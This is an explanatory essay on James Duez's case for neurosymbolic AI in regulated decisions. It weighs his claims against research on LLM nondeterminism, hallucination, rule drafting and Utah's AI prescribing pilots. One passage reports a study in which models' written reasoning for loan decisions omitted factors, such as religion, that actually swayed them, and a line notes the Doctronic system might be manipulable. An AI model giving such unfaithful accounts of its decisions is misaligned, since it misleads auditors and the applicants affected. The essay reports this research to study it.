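# James Duez on neurosymbolic AI, trust and explainability

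## Who is James Duez, and what has he argued?

James Duez is the chief executive and co-founder of Rainbird, a British company whose software automates decisions in banking, insurance, tax and other regulated work. In blog posts, trade magazines, podcasts and conference talks, he discusses when businesses can trust artificial intelligence (AI). His central claim is that a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, should not make a decision that an organisation may later have to defend. He would have a separate program make the decision by applying written rules, and use the LLM to handle language. This design is a kind of neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules.

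Duez and Ben Taylor founded Rainbird in Norwich in 2013. In an interview for Silicon UK's *Machine Intelligence*, Taylor traced the idea to an earlier business the two had shared, which analysed disputed motor claims between insurers. According to the company, Rainbird is the fifth business Duez has co-founded, and he is a former chief technology officer of several businesses. Of the two, Taylor, the company's technology chief, has the formal training in AI, with a degree in computer science and artificial intelligence from the University of Sussex. He then worked as a computer scientist at Adobe. Duez also belongs to the Forbes Technology Council, which reflects standing in business more than in research. DMZ, a Toronto start-up accelerator, describes the council as an invitation-only community of technology executives who can submit articles for publication.

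Duez sells the kind of system he recommends, and his blog posts close with an invitation to buy it.

### The technology behind the argument

An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights so that the network better predicts the next fragment of text, or token, across an enormous body of writing. Later rounds of training reward answers that people prefer or that a program can check. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next token; the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Most products pick with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. Many recent models write long intermediate working before they answer, but they produce it the same way. The weights contain no list of rules that an auditor could read.

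Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds passages from a chosen collection, such as a bank's lending policies, to an LLM's prompt. A search program finds the passages closest to the question, and the LLM writes its answer from the question and the passages together. The LLM can therefore draw on documents that were not in its training data, and a reader can compare the answer with the source. But the LLM still generates the answer token by token and may misread or overlook a passage. Duez accepts in *Agentic AI Needs Judgement, Not Just Autonomy* that retrieval improves access to information, but denies that it applies any logic to what it finds.

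In symbolic reasoning, people write down rules and a program called an inference engine applies them. Suppose a lender's policy sends any applicant whose repayments exceed 40 per cent of income to a second review. If an applicant has a monthly income of £2,000 and repayments of £900, the engine calculates 45 per cent and refers the case. It can list the rule and figures it used, and it will apply the rule the same way every time, even if 40 per cent is the wrong threshold. A knowledge graph stores this kind of material as a network of concepts linked by their relationships. Many organisations use such graphs only to hold facts. The "extended" graphs described in Rainbird's *About Us* also carry weights and represent expertise in a form the company's engine can reason over.

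Rule-based programs, known as expert systems, had their greatest commercial success in the 1980s. Engineers interviewed specialists and turned their answers into rules. The work was slow, and specialists often could not explain how they reached a judgement. Large rule sets were expensive to maintain because new rules could clash with old ones, and the programs broke down on unforeseen cases. Neural networks learn from examples instead, which suits images, speech and ordinary prose, where hand-written rules had never worked well. Scientific American recounts that neural networks pulled far ahead of symbolic methods in the early 2010s. In *Beyond Probability*, Duez says that the traditional obstacle was the time and expertise needed to build a graph, but that Rainbird's software now produces one from an organisation's documents in minutes.

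"Neurosymbolic" covers many designs. A researcher can build logical constraints into a network's training, or let a network propose solutions for a symbolic program to check. In Duez's design, the LLM hands the decision to a separate engine. Brandon Colelough, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, surveyed papers in the field and found that academic interest rose steeply from about 2021, Scientific American reports. Rainbird is also not the only company in the market. Meyer (2024), in *Generative AI can’t shake its reliability problem*, counted Elemental Cognition, the firm of the computer scientist David Ferrucci, among the pioneers.

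Researchers disagree about whether AI needs a neurosymbolic approach. d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, argues that it can fix unreliability that persists despite more computing power, reinforcement learning and prompts that make a model write out its steps. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, whose work helped to start the deep learning boom in 2012, have long held that the flaws of neural networks are not inherent to the approach, which would make a separate reasoning layer a fix for a temporary problem. D'Avila Garcez's support also does not extend to everything Duez proposes. The academic programme concerns how AI systems learn, and includes compressing models and reusing symbolic knowledge, whereas Duez adds a separate engine to an existing LLM.

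### His writing, from 2018 to 2026

Taylor wrote most of Rainbird's early articles on explainable AI. He was then chief executive and Duez was chairman, the title Samarnath gives Duez in *James Duez talks to AI Business*. Rainbird's website reposts articles under the names of staff, so it is easy to credit the wrong founder. For instance, Taylor wrote *Regulating the inscrutable*, which calls on policymakers not to leave transparency to the technology companies, but the notice of it, also titled *Regulating the inscrutable*, is under McQueen's name. Taylor also wrote *Explainable AI* for Computing in about 2018, and *Transparency in AI* for Computer Weekly while he was chief executive.

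The fullest of these early pieces is Taylor (2019), *Neural networks can disempower human workers*, published in AI Business on 22 August 2019. Taylor objected that only data scientists could follow how a neural network reached its results, so a company's own experts could not check them or justify them to a regulator. Taylor also argued that networks picked up accidental patterns in their data. For example, an insurer's system might raise premiums for everyone with a Renault because Renaults happened to be over-represented in a sample of dangerous drivers. Taylor proposed returning to rules-based AI that subject experts could set up and audit themselves.

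Rainbird also based an argument on European policy. The European published *Transparency is critical to an AI-led future* under John E. Kaye's name in about early 2019. The 
article observed that the EU's data protection law gave people a right to know about automation but no right to a rationale, and it advised businesses to buy auditable technology before stricter rules arrived. The writer speaks for Rainbird and claims to belong to Parliament's all-party group on AI. Rainbird lists Taylor as a member but not Duez, so Taylor is more likely than Duez to have written it. It is also uncertain who wrote *How do we instil trust in AI?*, an AI Business piece that Samarnath reposted.

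Duez certainly wrote one early article, which ran in AI Business, apparently in December 2019, just after the British general election. According to Samarnath's summary in *Why the ethical overhaul of the government’s approach to AI*, Duez asked for cross-party agreement on the ethical use of AI, which he thought the campaign had neglected. By then he was chief executive. His other early work focused more on productivity than on trust. In an undated interview, Tech Corridor's *The Disruptors*, he described how experts could encode their knowledge in visual "knowledge maps", and said that Rainbird made decisions 100 times faster and 25 per cent more accurately than top experts. Entrepreneur's *James Duez* page lists two similar articles, one of which presents intelligent automation as the only answer to wage inflation.

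LLMs changed both what Rainbird's founders criticised and what they proposed. Duez and Taylor co-wrote a white paper, *Realising the vision of Decision Intelligence with neurosymbolic Rainbird*, probably in 2023. "Decision intelligence" is a term used by Lorien Pratt, a computer scientist and Rainbird adviser, for the study of how decisions lead to outcomes. In the abstract, which Samarnath published, they acknowledge that models like GPT-4 are powerful creators of content but criticise them for lacking reasoning, logic and explainability. They propose connecting these models to knowledge graphs. People would build a model of a decision from documents and expertise, refine it with data, test it, and then ask it questions in ordinary language. The founders now wanted to combine rules with neural networks, which Taylor had wanted to replace with rules four years earlier.

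Duez's writing on LLMs and agents grew from there. An agent is an LLM-driven program that plans a task and acts through other software. *Beyond Probability*, an undated post on Rainbird's blog from before October 2025, argued that for decisions that matter, agents need a deterministic component, which always gives the same output for the same input. In *Automation Bias and the Deterministic Solution*, another undated post on the blog, Duez described the people who are supposed to catch an AI system's mistakes as poor guardians. He appears among the contributors to Data & AI Magazine's *Issue 11*, and the next issue carried an article on the EU AI Act that Rainbird later reposted.

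This emphasis differs from the 2019 articles, in which human involvement was the solution to opaque machines. The two positions are compatible if people do different work in each. Under Duez's plan, experts write and test the rules in advance, and nobody has to inspect a stream of finished outputs.

His main statement of 2025 was a blog post about an annual survey of the field by the investor Nathan Benaich. Benaich (2025), in *State of AI Report 2025*, published on 9 October, called 2025 "the year reasoning got real", because reasoning models had become more useful. Duez (2025), in *The State of AI 2025*, drew a lesson from the report that is in some tension with that headline. He argued that trust now decided whether large companies adopted AI, and that the future belonged to systems that reason logically over explicit knowledge.

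In a later post on Rainbird's blog, *AI Has Hit the Limits of Scale*, Duez quoted Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of LLMs, and Sutskever, who had said that the field was moving from an age of scaling to an age of research. Duez concluded that both were making the same point. They agree that computing power alone will not be enough, but Sutskever's remark does not endorse symbolic reasoning or even mention it. *Agentic AI Needs Judgement, Not Just Autonomy*, a subsequent post on the blog, explains most directly how agents and a reasoning engine would divide the work.

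In 2026 Duez gave a talk called "Govern the decision, not the model" at the AI in Financial Services conference. Its thesis, according to Rainbird's *Resources* page, was that most AI governance focuses on the wrong object. On a podcast from the analyst firm Analysis.Tech, apparently also in 2026, he separated the facts of a case from the policy that should govern it, and complained that most systems feed both to an LLM as one stream of text. He said LLMs can interview experts and draft knowledge graphs for people to test, but "they sit at the edges", as quoted in Rainbird's *James Duez joins Analysis.Tech’s The Lowdown*. *The Decision Layer*, an unsigned Rainbird essay from the same year, makes much the same case at greater length.

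### The argument in four steps

Duez is content for LLMs to draft and summarise. He confines his argument to decisions with regulatory, legal or financial consequences. He estimates that these make up around a third of business uses, but names no source.

1. LLMs predict and do not reason. An LLM's answer is a likely continuation of a text, in Duez's account, and not a conclusion drawn from the organisation's own rules. Splitting a task among several agents does not help, because each agent still relies on the same kind of prediction.

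2. Regulated decisions need reasons that an organisation can prove. Duez asks whether a system computes precisely over the knowledge it has been given, whether identical inputs always produce identical outputs, and whether an auditor can see exactly how it reached a decision. More accurate models would not satisfy him on their own, since a bank could have the right answer and still be unable to show why it was right.

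3. Human review does not close the gap. People tend to accept what an automated system tells them, a tendency that psychologists call automation bias. Duez adds that the problem grows as systems improve, because reviewers who rarely find a mistake stop looking for one.

4. An explicit reasoning engine does close it. In the example that Duez gives, an agent monitors payments and gathers the details of a suspicious one. It passes them to Rainbird, which applies the encoded regulations and the bank's policy and returns a decision with the chain of reasoning behind it. The agent then clears the payment, blocks it or escalates it.

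## Why does he say language models should not make high-stakes decisions?

Duez makes most of his case against LLMs in two blog posts. In *The State of AI 2025*, he names loan approvals, insurance claims, tax filings and medical eligibility as decisions for which an LLM's answers are unacceptable. LLMs "don't know when they're wrong", he writes, because they produce the statistically probable answer, which can be false. In *AI Has Hit the Limits of Scale*, he says companies that tested LLMs in bulk found that identical inputs produced different outputs, some answers were fiction, and nobody could validate the logic behind a decision. He names no companies and gives no figures.

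Duez says that LLMs produce predictions, but regulated businesses need judgements, by which he means conclusions that a system works out from an organisation's own rules. He would trust only a reasoning engine, even when an LLM gives the same answer. For example, if a loan applicant's repayments come to 45 per cent of income, an LLM might recommend a second review because texts about such applicants tend to continue that way. A reasoning engine would recommend one because the lender's rules require it when repayments exceed 40 per cent.

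This is an unusual sense of "judgement". People mostly use the word for cases the rules don't settle, as when an underwriter decides whether a gap in someone's employment matters. Many rules also begin as predictions. A 40 per cent limit, for example, reflects a lender's estimate of who will fail to repay. Duez's real requirement is that somebody can read how the facts lead to the decision.

Duez sets three preconditions for using AI in regulated work: precision, determinism and auditability. Precision means handling knowledge as exactly as Excel handles numbers, and auditability means showing the logic that actually led to the outcome. Human decision-makers do not meet these conditions. Two underwriters can disagree about the same file, yet regulated firms have always relied on them. He therefore needs a reason to hold software to a stricter standard than staff, but he gives none in either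 post.

He also thinks that the usual remedies do not fix the faults. He objects that RAG only puts a policy document in a prompt. Putting the 40 per cent rule in a prompt makes the right answer more likely, whereas coding it in a program determines what the computer will do. Agents receive their instructions in prompts too, so the same objection applies to them. Their errors can also add up. If five agents work in sequence, each is right 95 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the chain is right about 77 per cent of the time. Duez says little about chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its steps before it answers, beyond listing it among methods that "have not entirely delivered".

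### Repeatability

Duez is right that most LLM products give varying answers. One cause is that the software picks randomly among likely tokens. A developer can switch this off by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token. Answers still vary even then, and Horace He explained why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab released in September 2025.

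Horace He sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a Chinese open-weight model, at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace, and the other eight with "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference like this can change which one the model selects, and the rest of the text then diverges. A server processes many customers' requests together,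 and the number in each batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, so one customer's answer can depend on how busy the server is.

The lab rewrote the relevant operations to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the best version of the fix and 26 seconds without it. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) described how its developers had built the method into SGLang, open-source software for running LLMs. The lack of determinism results from how companies run the models, although Duez calls it an innate limitation in *The State of AI 2025*, which appeared after both publications. A bank can remove it from a model it hosts itself, but depends on the provider if it rents one.

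Repeatability would not make a language model's answers correct. A deterministic model that invents a court case will invent the same one each time it gets the same prompt. Repeatability also would not ensure that a lender treats similar applicants alike, because the guarantee covers only identical text. If one application includes an extra sentence about hobbies, the model may respond differently, while a rule about income and debt would ignore that sentence. But a rule engine cannot detect that a threshold is wrong, so Duez's complaint that LLMs do not know when they are wrong applies to it as well.

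### Invented facts

Some of the best measurements of hallucination come from law. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked every law and precedent that LLMs mentioned in 189 exam answers. When OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, was given no worked examples, 236 of its 681 mentions (34.7 per cent) were hallucinations. The paper counts misquotations of real laws as hallucinations, as well as inventions. Across all the models, the hallucination rate was 66.9 per cent for precedents and 14.8 per cent for laws.

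Retrieval does not eliminate hallucinations. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation of commercial legal research tools built on RAG, some of which vendors had marketed as hallucination-free. The tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 per cent of queries. General-purpose models hallucinated on at least 58 per cent, but that figure comes from a different study, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much retrieval helps.

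*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) compared eight ChatGPT models from late 2023 to late 2025 and found that newer models did not consistently produce fewer false legal citations. According to *Commit or Abstain?*, GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. However, *Who Checks the Citations?* is more positive about agents than Duez is. Its researchers planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked models to find them. Using GPT-5 in agents that could search legal databases in several steps improved its detection rate by 26.2 per cent. GPT-5 caught 95.2 per cent of the altered quotations but only 52.8 per cent of the wrong page references.

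Automated estimates of these rates can be too high when the source used to check citations is incomplete. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) checked the same LLM-written text against two versions of a national registry, made ten weeks apart. The measured hallucination rate was 15 to 21 per cent with the first version and 0.1 to 1.1 per cent with the second. The first version was incomplete, and all 54 citations that it flagged named real articles of law. The Japanese study avoids this problem because a person judged each mention.

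Duez's claim that LLMs invent facts therefore holds for the models of 2025, even with retrieval. The stronger models of late 2026 may do better, and a company would need to measure them on its own cases. The number of court cases cannot show whether models have improved, because lawyers' growing use of AI would raise that number even if the error rate fell. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a public tracker that had recorded 2,203 such cases, 1,264 of them from 2026.

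### Written reasoning

Duez demands the logic behind a decision and rejects any "after-the-event prediction as to what might have happened". Many LLMs now write out their reasoning before they answer, so that description does not quite fit them, but the order does not prove that the written reasoning determined the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) offers a test, which is to replace a step with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, the step was irrelevant.

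Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested the point on decisions like those Duez writes about. Seven models acted as loan officers for 2,500 synthetic applications, and screened job candidates and university applicants. Another LLM wrote paired versions of each application that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's religion. The researchers counted a factor as hidden if it significantly changed the approval rate but the model's reasoning cited it in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the two versions received different decisions.

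Hidden factors influenced every model's decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence identified them as members of a minority religion, yet it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Google's Gemma 3 27B favoured applicants with good English by 4.8 percentage points and formally written applications by 4.4.

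These effects are small, and some of the paired applications may have differed in unintended ways. The researchers had already discarded 42 per cent of their candidate factors for that reason. A hidden factor can also be legitimate. Still, the study used the kind of decision Duez has in mind, and a compliance officer who read the model's reasoning would usually have found no mention of religion.

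Some evidence also supports models' explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether other models could predict what an LLM would do more accurately when given its explanation of its behaviour. For the best models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. They evidently contain information about how a model decides, but an auditor could not treat them as a complete record.

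Duez goes too far, however, when he calls LLMs "impossible to audit". Arcuschin and colleagues audited seven of them from the outside by changing the inputs and counting the decisions. A regulator could use this method to show that a lender's system favours one group. Duez's objection is stronger in the case of a rejected applicant, who could not use it to learn why the bank said no.

### Has scaling run out?

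Duez relies on Marcus and Sutskever for his claim that more computing power will not fix these faults. The Marcus essay he cites, *A trillion dollars is a terrible thing to waste*, criticises the money spent on models that remain unreliable. Like Duez, Marcus favours combining neural networks with symbolic methods, and he has argued for this for years.

Sutskever fits less well. His remark about an "age of research" comes from a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in which he complained that models generalise far worse than people and was looking for better ways for them to learn. Shortly afterwards he added that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing. Duez says Sutskever called for research that includes "structure, reasoning and scientific grounding", but that wording is Duez's own.

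Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to measure how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time did so on 2.5 per cent of projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent that November. It still fell short on nearly three projects in five, which would be a poor record for deciding insurance claims. But such fast improvement makes it hard to treat any weakness as permanent.

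Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the recent growth in capabilities had come mainly from algorithmic progress rather than more computing power. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Kaplan was describing one company's models, however, and still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His account supports Duez's doubts about buying more chips, but not the conclusion that LLMs' weaknesses are innate, because better methods made the LLMs themselves more capable.

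Mathematics is even harder for Duez to explain. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a central conjecture about the limits of efficient computation. Lean rejects a proof if a single step fails, so text that merely sounded right would not have passed. Duez's claim that LLMs predict and do not reason is wrong as a general statement, because they can reason validly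 while generating tokens by prediction.

The proofs still give Duez some support, because mathematicians could accept them quickly once Lean, a symbolic program, had checked them. But a neural network did the reasoning in them, whereas Duez gives that job to the symbolic program. Lean also needs an exact statement of what to prove, and a question such as whether a payment looks suspicious doesn't have one until somebody writes it.

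### Utah's prescribing pilots

In 2026 Utah began to let AI systems make a regulated decision within narrow limits, starting with a pilot for prescription renewals by Doctronic, a health technology company. The company's proposal, part of the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), describes a "multi-agent AI system" that questions patients about side effects, allergies and other medicines and then applies clinical guidelines. The company must tell patients that they are dealing with generative AI, and an LLM reviews every conversation. The proposal mentions no separate rules engine that makes the decision, so Doctronic's system seems close to what Duez warns against, though with strict limits.

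It may renew only the 192 medicines on a fixed list, which excludes controlled substances, and may not start or change a treatment. It must pass complex cases to a physician. For the first 250 patients, physicians approve every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they review the decisions afterwards, and then they check 5 to 10 per cent each month.

About three months after the launch, licensed practitioners were still authorising every request, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but an outside test had found that users might be able to manipulate the system. The law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the state's Medical Licensing Board sent a letter in April urging Utah to suspend the pilot. Eleven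 of the board's 14 members signed it, according to the department's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

A clinician reviewed every renewal in those first months, so the results could not show whether the AI is safe on its own. The pilot does show what one regulator will accept. Utah asked for hard limits, monthly reports and measured agreement with physicians, but did not require determinism. Doctronic promised to log every decision point for "full traceability of the clinical reasoning process". If the log consists of the model's written reasoning, the loan experiment gives reason to doubt that promise. Duez could fairly point out that Utah had to suspend enforcement of some of its licensing rules before the pilot could begin.

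Utah's other pilots provide less evidence. DevStyler reports that Legion Health's chatbot renews certain psychiatric medicines under similar restrictions, but does not make clear whether the chatbot or a set of fixed rules makes the final decision. Nolla Health's system, which began issuing first prescriptions for acne in October, uses a questionnaire and a five-angle scan of the patient's face. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) does not identify the software that turns these into a prescription, so the pilot is not yet evidence for or against LLMs. Nolla needs the state's written approval, no serious adverse events and 95 per cent agreement with physicians to move to each new stage. Duez would also want to see the reasons for each prescription.

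## What does he propose instead, and would it work as he says?

Duez would keep LLMs in a decision system but limit them to reading and writing. An LLM first drafts a knowledge graph from an organisation's policies and the relevant regulations. The organisation's experts correct the draft and run test cases through it. When a real case arrives, an LLM can extract the facts from letters, forms or a conversation. The inference engine applies the rules to those facts, returns a decision and records each rule it used. An LLM can then turn that record into an explanation for the customer.

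The engine works backwards from the question, a method called backward chaining. To decide on a loan, it finds the rules that bear on approval, then the facts those rules need, and requests only those facts. According to *THE RAE PLATFORM*, Rainbird's page for its current software, the engine can also get facts from a company's own systems or by asking a person.

### Two arrangements

In *Automation Bias and the Deterministic Solution*, Duez describes two ways to connect an LLM to the engine. In one, the LLM answers the question and the engine checks the answer against the graph. In the other, which he calls "pure determinism", the engine alone makes the decision and the LLM only translates between ordinary language and the engine. He prefers the second for high-stakes decisions because the LLM never has authority over them, and he adds that it must not be able to override the engine.

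Research on Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks shows another drawback of using the engine as a checker. This commercial product tests a chatbot's answers against a company's policy. An, Bayless and colleagues explain in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* that three LLMs each translate an answer into logic. The system approves the answer only if the translations agree and a solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of formulas, finds that the answer follows from the policy.

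In 1,689 test decisions, Amazon's system wrongly approved an answer ten times. Amazon reports this as 99.4 per cent "soundness", meaning the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals. A system that approved nothing would score 100 per cent. Amazon's system approved only 14.9 per cent of the correct answers, and ten of its 179 approvals were wrong. AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses in its product announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). In this test, the system's accuracy, meaning the share of all decisions that were correct, was 42.4 per cent, although nobody had corrected the LLM-drafted policies beforehand.

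Amazon accepts the low approval rate because a chatbot can revise a rejected answer or pass the customer to a person. A low approval rate would be expensive for a lender. Duez's preferred arrangement avoids this problem because it has no free-form answer to check, but an LLM may still have to supply the facts.

### A loan application

Suppose a lender requires an income of at least £25,000 and debt payments of at most 40 per cent of income. An applicant earns £24,000 and pays £7,200 a year towards debts, which is 30 per cent of income. The engine declines the application, and its trace shows that the application failed the income rule. The applicant can see that they were £1,000 short and that their debts were not the problem.

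Suppose the LLM misreads the income as £42,000. The debt payments fall to 17 per cent of income, and the application passes both rules. The engine will approve the loan every time it receives those facts, and the audit trail will show no error. An auditor would have to check the payslip to find the mistake.

Rainbird's *The Ultimate AI Trust Layer* promises "completely eliminating the hallucination problem". The engine removes one kind of hallucination, because it cannot invent a rule while deciding, but an LLM can still supply a false fact beforehand or misdescribe the decision afterwards. If an LLM extracts each of five facts correctly 99 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all five right in about 95 per cent of cases (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951). Some of the remaining errors would be harmless, such as reading £24,000 as £24,500, but others would be harmful. *LLM-Assisted Formalization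 Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) notes that automated extraction in earlier legal research missed sums of money and dates.

The design allows some remedies. A lender could take the income from payroll or bank data instead of using the LLM for that step. It could also write its explanations from fixed templates, as Amazon does when it shows formal rules to non-experts. Rainbird attaches a degree of certainty to every fact, so a doubtful reading could lower the certainty of the decision. That helps only if the LLM can detect that its reading is doubtful, and Duez himself complains that LLMs can't detect their own errors.

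### Can LLMs write the rules?

Duez says LLMs have cut the time needed to build a graph from months to "days or even hours", and in *Beyond Probability* he puts it at minutes. Rainbird makes a more cautious claim on its current product page, that software turns a documented procedure into a working model in around an hour, "ready for your experts to review".

Reviewing the rules can take much longer than drafting them. Amazon's system turned a 274-page document into 1,467 rules. An expert who spent five minutes on each would need about 122 hours, or three working weeks, before testing how the rules interact.

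How much correction a draft needs depends on the model and the text. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had LLMs translate US tax forms and their instructions into code, then tested the code on returns that accountants had prepared separately. For the 2025 tax year, the program that GPT-6 wrote in a single pass got 95 per cent of returns right. Claude Opus 5.5's program got 52.5 per cent right, and GPT-5.5's got 17.5 per cent.

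The researchers then ran each program on a different set of worked returns and had the LLM rewrite the code for the boxes on the form that the program got wrong. On the accountants' returns, the score for GPT-6's program rose to 100 per cent and the score for GPT-5.5's to 95 per cent. When GPT-6 calculated the returns itself, without writing a program, it got 66 per cent right, even with web search. This is strong evidence for Duez's division of labour, because the same model did much better at writing rules than at deciding cases.

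Tests like these also have limits. Duez says automated testing of logical pathways can verify a deterministic system, whereas a probabilistic one can only be evaluated statistically. The accountants' returns exercised 73 per cent of the branches in the tax program, so even a perfect score left more than a quarter untested. Software can generate cases for the other branches, but somebody has to know the right answers. Regression tests, which rerun old cases after every change, catch rules that have broken but not rules that were wrong from the start.

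Human programmers make mistakes too. Han and colleagues compared 50 of Claude Opus 5.5's calculations with those in a reference program. Claude was wrong in six of the seven that differed. The reference program was wrong in the other, where it gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit instead of $200,000.

Tax forms suit this approach because they already consist of step-by-step instructions. In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) of IBM tested a system close to Duez's design on a wider range of policies. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to write the rules, a smaller LLM to extract the facts of each case and a solver to decide the answer. They compared this with giving the smaller LLM the whole policy and asking it for the answer. The results with the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B were as follows.

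| Task | LLM alone | LLM with rules and solver |
|---|---|---|
| Airline baggage fees | 38% | 100% |
| Income tax | 7% | 31% |
| Basketball transfer rules | 25% | 48% |
| Workplace conduct policy | 95% | 96% |

The income tax score was 31 per cent with each of the four smaller LLMs that Nair and colleagues tried. All four used the same set of rules, so the rules were probably at fault, and the team acknowledges that some of its translations had gaps. The LLMs tested without the solver were also weaker than the best models of late 2026, so a lender that could afford a stronger model might gain less from the solver.

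Duez could answer that his experts would have found the gaps. Amazon's researchers tested this on Ryanair's refund policy. The policy first refuses refunds to anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated, but later makes exceptions, such as for passengers the airline refused to board. The LLM wrote both as unconditional rules, which contradicted each other. Correcting the LLM's version took several hours of human work. On 62 test cases, wrong approvals then fell from two to none, and the share of correct answers that the system approved rose from 25 to 45.5 per cent. The test was small, but the gain supports Duez's reliance on expert review.

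Some mistakes are hard to spot even in review. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) tested an automatic check that turns each rule back into English and compares it with the original sentence. The check caught 17 of the 18 errors of the most common type. The errors it missed dropped a condition or named the wrong object but stayed close to the original wording, and a tired reviewer could easily miss those too.

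Duez's two posts on the design give no error rate for LLM-drafted graphs, and neither do Rainbird's pages for its current platform and for Rainbird Co-Author, an earlier drafting tool. Aethis, which has a similar product, has published benchmarks. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) report that Aethis's engine matched the expected answer in all 225 of their scenarios. They attribute this to the engine running the rules exactly as written, so the score does not show that the rules match the law. On 949 cases from LegalBench, an independent benchmark, the engine was more accurate than three leading LLMs.

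The Aethis paper also supports Duez on repeatability. GPT-5.4's score on the insurance scenarios rose from 96.6 to 100 per cent between March and April 2026, although its version name did not change. A bank that tested the model in March would have been using a different system in April without knowing it. It can, however, keep a fixed version of its own rules. Simpson and colleagues concede that their design moves uncertainty into the writing of the rules rather than removing it.

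### Terms that need judgement

The solver made almost no difference on the workplace conduct policy because the LLM had already made the difficult judgement when it extracted the facts. If a lender required "stable employment", an LLM would likewise have to decide whether a freelancer's history counts as stable before the engine could apply the rule. The lender could instead require two years with the same employer, which is easy to check, but it would then turn away a nurse who moved to another hospital last year.

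People disagree about such questions too. In *Know Your Limits*, by Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), two annotators trained in formal reasoning judged whether statements followed from clauses in real confidentiality agreements, and disagreed on 19 per cent of cases. The researchers then had five LLMs translate the clauses into logic for a solver. Only one of the five, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was more accurate this way than when asked directly, improving from 63.1 to 74.5 per cent.

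A solver uses only assumptions that someone has written down. One agreement covered information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed". A lawyer would take that to include information given in conversation, but under the study's strict logic this follows only if someone adds that speech is a form of disclosure. Wang and colleagues found that LLMs tend to add such assumptions without stating them, whereas the solver tends to report that there is too little information. The solver's error is safer for a bank, but it leaves more cases for staff.

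Duez allows for rules that are uncertain. He describes his graphs as networks of "probabilities, weights and rules", and according to Rainbird's product page, each rule and fact carries a "certainty factor". An underwriter might say, for example, that a recent change of job supports the conclusion "income is unstable" with 60 per cent certainty. The engine combines these numbers by a fixed formula, so the same facts always produce the same confidence. But the 60 per cent is still an estimate, and a lender would have to check it against repayment records, as with any statistical model. Duez's contrast between probabilistic and deterministic AI is therefore less sharp than he suggests. The advantage of his probabilities is that people can read and change them.

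Rainbird's sample mortgage decision is an approval marked "100% certain", which can only mean certain given the facts and the rules. In the same sample, the engine can also refer a case, and it approves an application only when nothing needs an underwriter's judgement. This is a sensible way to handle vague terms, but the more cases the engine refers, the less work it saves.

### What "causal" means

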